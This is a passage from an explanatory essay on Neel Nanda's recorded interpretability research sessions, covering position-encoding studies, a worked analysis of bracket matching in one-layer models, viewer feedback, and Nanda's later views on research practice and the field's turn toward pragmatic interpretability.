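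Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, studied a task closer to Nanda's, in which a model copies ten tokens after a delay. They kept the text length fixed and trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens. At other delays, the model without position encodings did best. RoPE, the standard method in current language models, did worst. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. But when they trained the models on a second copying task with delays of 45 to 55, the model without encodings got worse at the first task, even at the delays it had trained on, while the RoPE model did not.

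Models without encodings are also slower to train. Gelberg and colleagues measured how strongly the first training updates push heads towards attending to the previous token, which is the pattern Nanda's model had to learn. This effect was much weaker without encodings, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Their models without encodings also had a higher loss than RoPE models throughout training.

They then tried removing the encodings late in training, using RoPE for 14,000 steps and training without it for another 2,000. The resulting model matched the loss of one that kept RoPE for all 16,000 steps and beat one that never had it. So the encodings seem to matter most while the model is learning, and it can manage without them afterwards if it has time to adjust.

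Some large models now leave position encodings out of some layers from the start. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the attention layers that read the whole text have none. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that such models get information about position mainly from the other layers, which favour nearby text.

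They compare layers before training, when attention is still roughly even. If a layer averages over everything so far, its outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 have a similarity of about 0.995, so they are almost indistinguishable to a later layer. If it averages over only the last 128 tokens, the similarity is about 0.92, and it stays the same for any two positions ten tokens apart once the text is longer than the window. In their experiments with models of up to 350 million parameters, this bias toward nearby tokens became stronger during training. Nanda's two-layer model shows that the causal mask does reveal position, but over thousands of tokens these local layers provide a much clearer signal.

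## The 2023 recordings and how viewers and Nanda judged the format

For the first recording, Nanda made up a task and trained a model to do it. The later ones are about things that language models learn on their own. The two-part *real-time research walkthrough* on mover heads makes up more than half of all the research footage he has published. Nanda used "mover heads" rather than "name movers" in the title, so he was probably interested in more than the heads from the IOI circuit. The other pair of videos is about how a one-layer toy language model balances parentheses.

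Nanda appears not to have written up either investigation, so anyone who wants the results has to watch the videos. But the bracket problem is simple enough that a reader can work out what a one-layer model could do with it.

### Why bracket matching suits a one-layer model

If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, a string of brackets is balanced when the total is zero and the running total never falls below zero. A negative running total would mean that a bracket had closed before it opened.

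| String | Running total | Average score at the end | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.5 | No |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | No |

A single attention head can test the first condition. If it spreads its attention evenly over *n* brackets and each bracket's value is its score, the head's output is the total score divided by *n*, which is zero exactly when the total is zero.

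The even average can't test the second condition because it ignores order. `()()` and `())(` contain the same brackets, so the head's output at the end is the same for both. The causal mask helps a little. At the third bracket of `())(`, the head attends to only three brackets, which average −1/3, so the MLP there could flag the mistake. But the flag would stay at that position, and the last position would need another attention layer to retrieve it. The previous-token task had the same problem with one layer.

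Predicting the next token is easier than judging whole strings. A language model only needs to track whether a bracket is still open, which is the case when the running total is above zero. The total never goes negative in well-formed text, so the second condition always holds. For example, the average after `(()` is 1/3, so a closing bracket may follow, but after `(())` it is 0 and a closing bracket would be a mistake.

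Ordinary text makes this harder. The words between the brackets score 0 and lower the average, so one open bracket gives 0.1 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.002 in a text of 500. A head could avoid this by attending mainly to brackets, although ten finished pairs and one open bracket would still give only 1/21, or about 0.05. The average also mixes up depth and length, since one open bracket in five tokens gives the same result as two in ten. When a text uses more than one kind of bracket, their order matters too. The next bracket to close is the square one after `([x` and the round one after `[(x`, but an even average is identical in both cases. A model with positional embeddings might distinguish them by giving more weight to the later bracket.

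All of this follows from the task, but Nanda's model may do something else. There is some evidence that networks use averages for this task. Researchers who studied a model trained only to classify bracket strings believe that it tracks the proportion of opening brackets rather than a running count. One of its first-layer heads attends about equally to everything that follows a given bracket, and writes opposite signals for opening and closing brackets. If the proportion is *p*, the average score is 2*p* − 1, so testing for a proportion of one half is the same as testing for an average of zero. But unlike a one-layer language model, that model could read in both directions and had later layers to combine the results.

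### Baker's lesson and "surface area"

Viewers' comments under Nanda's post are about the first recording. The most detailed came from Garrett Baker, who said he had learned a lot about experiment design and had spotted possible mistakes in his own work. When Nanda asked what they were, Baker said he used to experiment without any theory of how the network did the task. He plotted things and multiplied weights by other weights. Sometimes he got an interesting picture, but he didn't know what to do with it because he had no prior guess for it to change.

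Nanda only partly agreed with this lesson. He thought it was good to form hypotheses and test them repeatedly, but said a researcher sometimes can't know what to expect, as when his modular addition network turned out to use trigonometry. A researcher can also become too sure of a wrong idea. He said it was also valid, but harder, to start without any real hypothesis, apply a standard set of tools, and use the results to form a hypothesis to test.

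He also said that research is much easier with some "surface area" on the problem. When Baker asked what that meant, Nanda described it as a fuzzy intuition about having some grasp of what is happening, well short of a full understanding. In practice, it means he has a list in his head of confusing observations, half-useful ideas and things to look into next. He asks himself whether he has any surface area on a problem and, if he has little, which experiment would give him more. He admitted that it wasn't a perfectly reliable guide.

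Baker came away resolved to start from hypotheses, which is a bit odd because Nanda thinks his biggest insights came from exploring without them. A similar tension came up in a 2023 interview for The Inside View, when Nanda said that people underestimate how far hypotheses can drive this research. The interviewer remembered him insisting on another podcast that researchers must be willing to be surprised. Nanda replied that both were true. A researcher who can come up with four explanations in five minutes is in a much stronger position than one who comes up with none, even if all four are probably wrong. Someone with no expectations has trouble noticing that a result is surprising.

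His work on a model that plays the board game Othello is a good example. Earlier researchers had trained the model to predict moves and wanted to know whether it tracked the board. They looked for a direction in its activations that meant "this square is black", but such linear probes failed, and they had to use more complicated ones. This was strange, since models usually seem to represent things as directions. Nanda found directions that stood for "same colour as the player to move" and "opposite colour" instead. This was a more useful way to describe the board because the model had to predict both sides' moves. The first guess was wrong, but the failed probes would not have seemed puzzling without it.

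Baker's tools may also have contributed to his trouble. The standard methods give results with a known interpretation. For example, a head's direct contribution to the logit difference has units and a sign, so a researcher can immediately notice an unexpected value. The product of two arbitrary weight matrices often has no such meaning. Undirected exploration probably works better for Nanda than for a beginner because he knows what most of his plots should look like.

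### Other viewers

Baker's one criticism was that Nanda explained the code he typed himself but not the code that Copilot, an AI autocomplete tool, filled in for him. Baker wanted him to say what Copilot had written and why that was the code Nanda wanted. Nanda said he would keep this in mind and wondered whether he should turn Copilot off.

Logan Riggs watched the video with a group of five. They enjoyed pausing it to predict what would happen next, had no criticisms and wanted a second part. Nanda was impressed that five interested people were in one place. The group's method resembles an exercise he recommended in 2025: stopping after a paper's introduction, predicting the methods and main results, and then comparing the predictions with the paper. A viewer can pause a recording at many more points, since each choice of experiment is shown before its result.

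MadHatter, who found the learning-rate bug, wanted to know "how the story ends". Gabe M, who was new to the field, hoped that Nanda and other AI safety researchers would make more videos of themselves working, in the style of a developer's video diary or a livestream.

This is very little evidence, since only six people besides Nanda commented. Two, Arthur Conmy and dkirmani, wrote only about the science, and Conmy said he had just skimmed the post and video. The other four praised the recording, but only Baker described something he would do differently. All four had chosen to watch a long technical video and comment on it on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who already care about AI safety. People who gave up after ten minutes had little reason to comment. Baker's account is still useful because it is specific, but we can't infer from it how often viewers learn something like that.

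Audience figures are scarce too. The first mover-heads video had about 2,700 plays by August 2024, roughly a year after Nanda published it, though a play doesn't mean that someone watched for two hours. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours mentions a video with 30,000 views in which Nanda reads through a well-known paper. That video would appeal to anyone who wants to understand the paper, whereas few people will be looking for an unfinished experiment on mover heads.

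Three later LessWrong posts link to the first recording. One is an illustrated explanation of induction heads and another is a weekly digest. The third argues that alignment researchers should collect data about how they work, mainly so that AI systems can learn to help them. It adds that recordings could help other people understand the job, and gives Nanda's as an example.

### Nanda's advice in 2025

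In September 2025, Nanda updated his advice for people who want to enter the field and still recommended the recordings, both as examples of very small exploratory projects and for their mindset and pace. He thinks a researcher whose experiments run quickly should make a new plot at least every few minutes.

Nanda now divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. Newcomers are often uncomfortable with exploration because they feel they should always have a plan. Nanda says he often spends more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be. The aim of exploration is to learn as much as possible about different aspects of the problem for the time spent. A researcher who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem.

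He also sorts research skills by how soon a person finds out whether they did well. That takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding when to drop a project, and months for coming up with good ideas. Recordings of one to three hours can mostly show only the skills with fast feedback. Nanda thinks beginners should learn those first anyway, through throwaway projects of one to five days, so this limit matters less for them than for someone planning a longer project.

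His view of the subjects has changed much more. He no longer recommends new work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, a category in which he includes his own work on modular addition. He argues that researchers have established that such models are sometimes interpretable, and that the models are too artificial for detailed findings to carry over to real ones. The previous-token model from the first recording is clearly a toy model of this kind.

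The bracket model is a less clear case, because it was a toy language model. Induction heads are the best argument for studying toy language models. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic first found these heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, and then in models with up to 13 billion parameters. He later found them in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But even in 2023, he complained to The Inside View about people who build elaborate theories on toy models and never check them in a real model.

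He has also raised his standards for circuit analysis, which includes the IOI work and probably the mover-heads sessions. He now wants a new circuit to reveal some deeper property of the model that isn't obvious. He still lists activation patching as an essential technique, but when researchers had found the components responsible for a task, it was often unclear what to do next. Layers and attention heads tend to do several unrelated things, and the simple account of a circuit often turned out to be incomplete. He suggests attribution graphs, which approximate the model using parts that are easier to interpret and then trace how those parts affect one another. These concerns matter little for a beginner's practice projects, where he says novelty isn't the goal.

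The way of working in the videos has also become dated. In 2022 Nanda considered turning Copilot off. By 2025 he said it was a mistake not to make AI a core part of writing code, and he recommended Cursor, an editor built around it. He made two exceptions. Someone learning a new library should first try writing the code alone, and if AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, the researcher should rewrite it by hand before publishing. Both exceptions address the problem Baker had raised, that code can appear on the screen without anybody explaining why it is right.

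### After the guide

By the time he wrote this advice, Nanda thought the dream of completely reverse engineering a model was "basically doomed". He expects models to have some understandable high-level structure, plus a very long tail of minor behaviors that nobody will ever fully list. That December, he, Smith and their colleagues announced their team's change of direction, saying they would choose problems by comparative advantage and measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued for proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety problem that researchers can test on today's models.

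Anthropic's interpretability team, where Nanda learned the older approach, has since made a similar change. Its long-term goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Another is that the team increasingly has to find out why a model misbehaved. These investigations often begin with an unexplained observation, so the exploratory habits in the recordings should still be useful.

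Nick Cammarata, whose filmed reading gave Nanda the idea for his videos, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. An older image model had helped persuade the field otherwise, because researchers could understand almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

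If that is right, researchers can go back to looking at a network's own parts and watching data flow through them, much as Nanda does in the recordings. Cammarata, who calls the idea a working hypothesis, wants AI agents to run the experiments in large numbers, though. The idea addresses only part of Nanda's objection to circuit analysis, because that objection was about attention heads and whole layers, and Cammarata's evidence is mainly about neurons.
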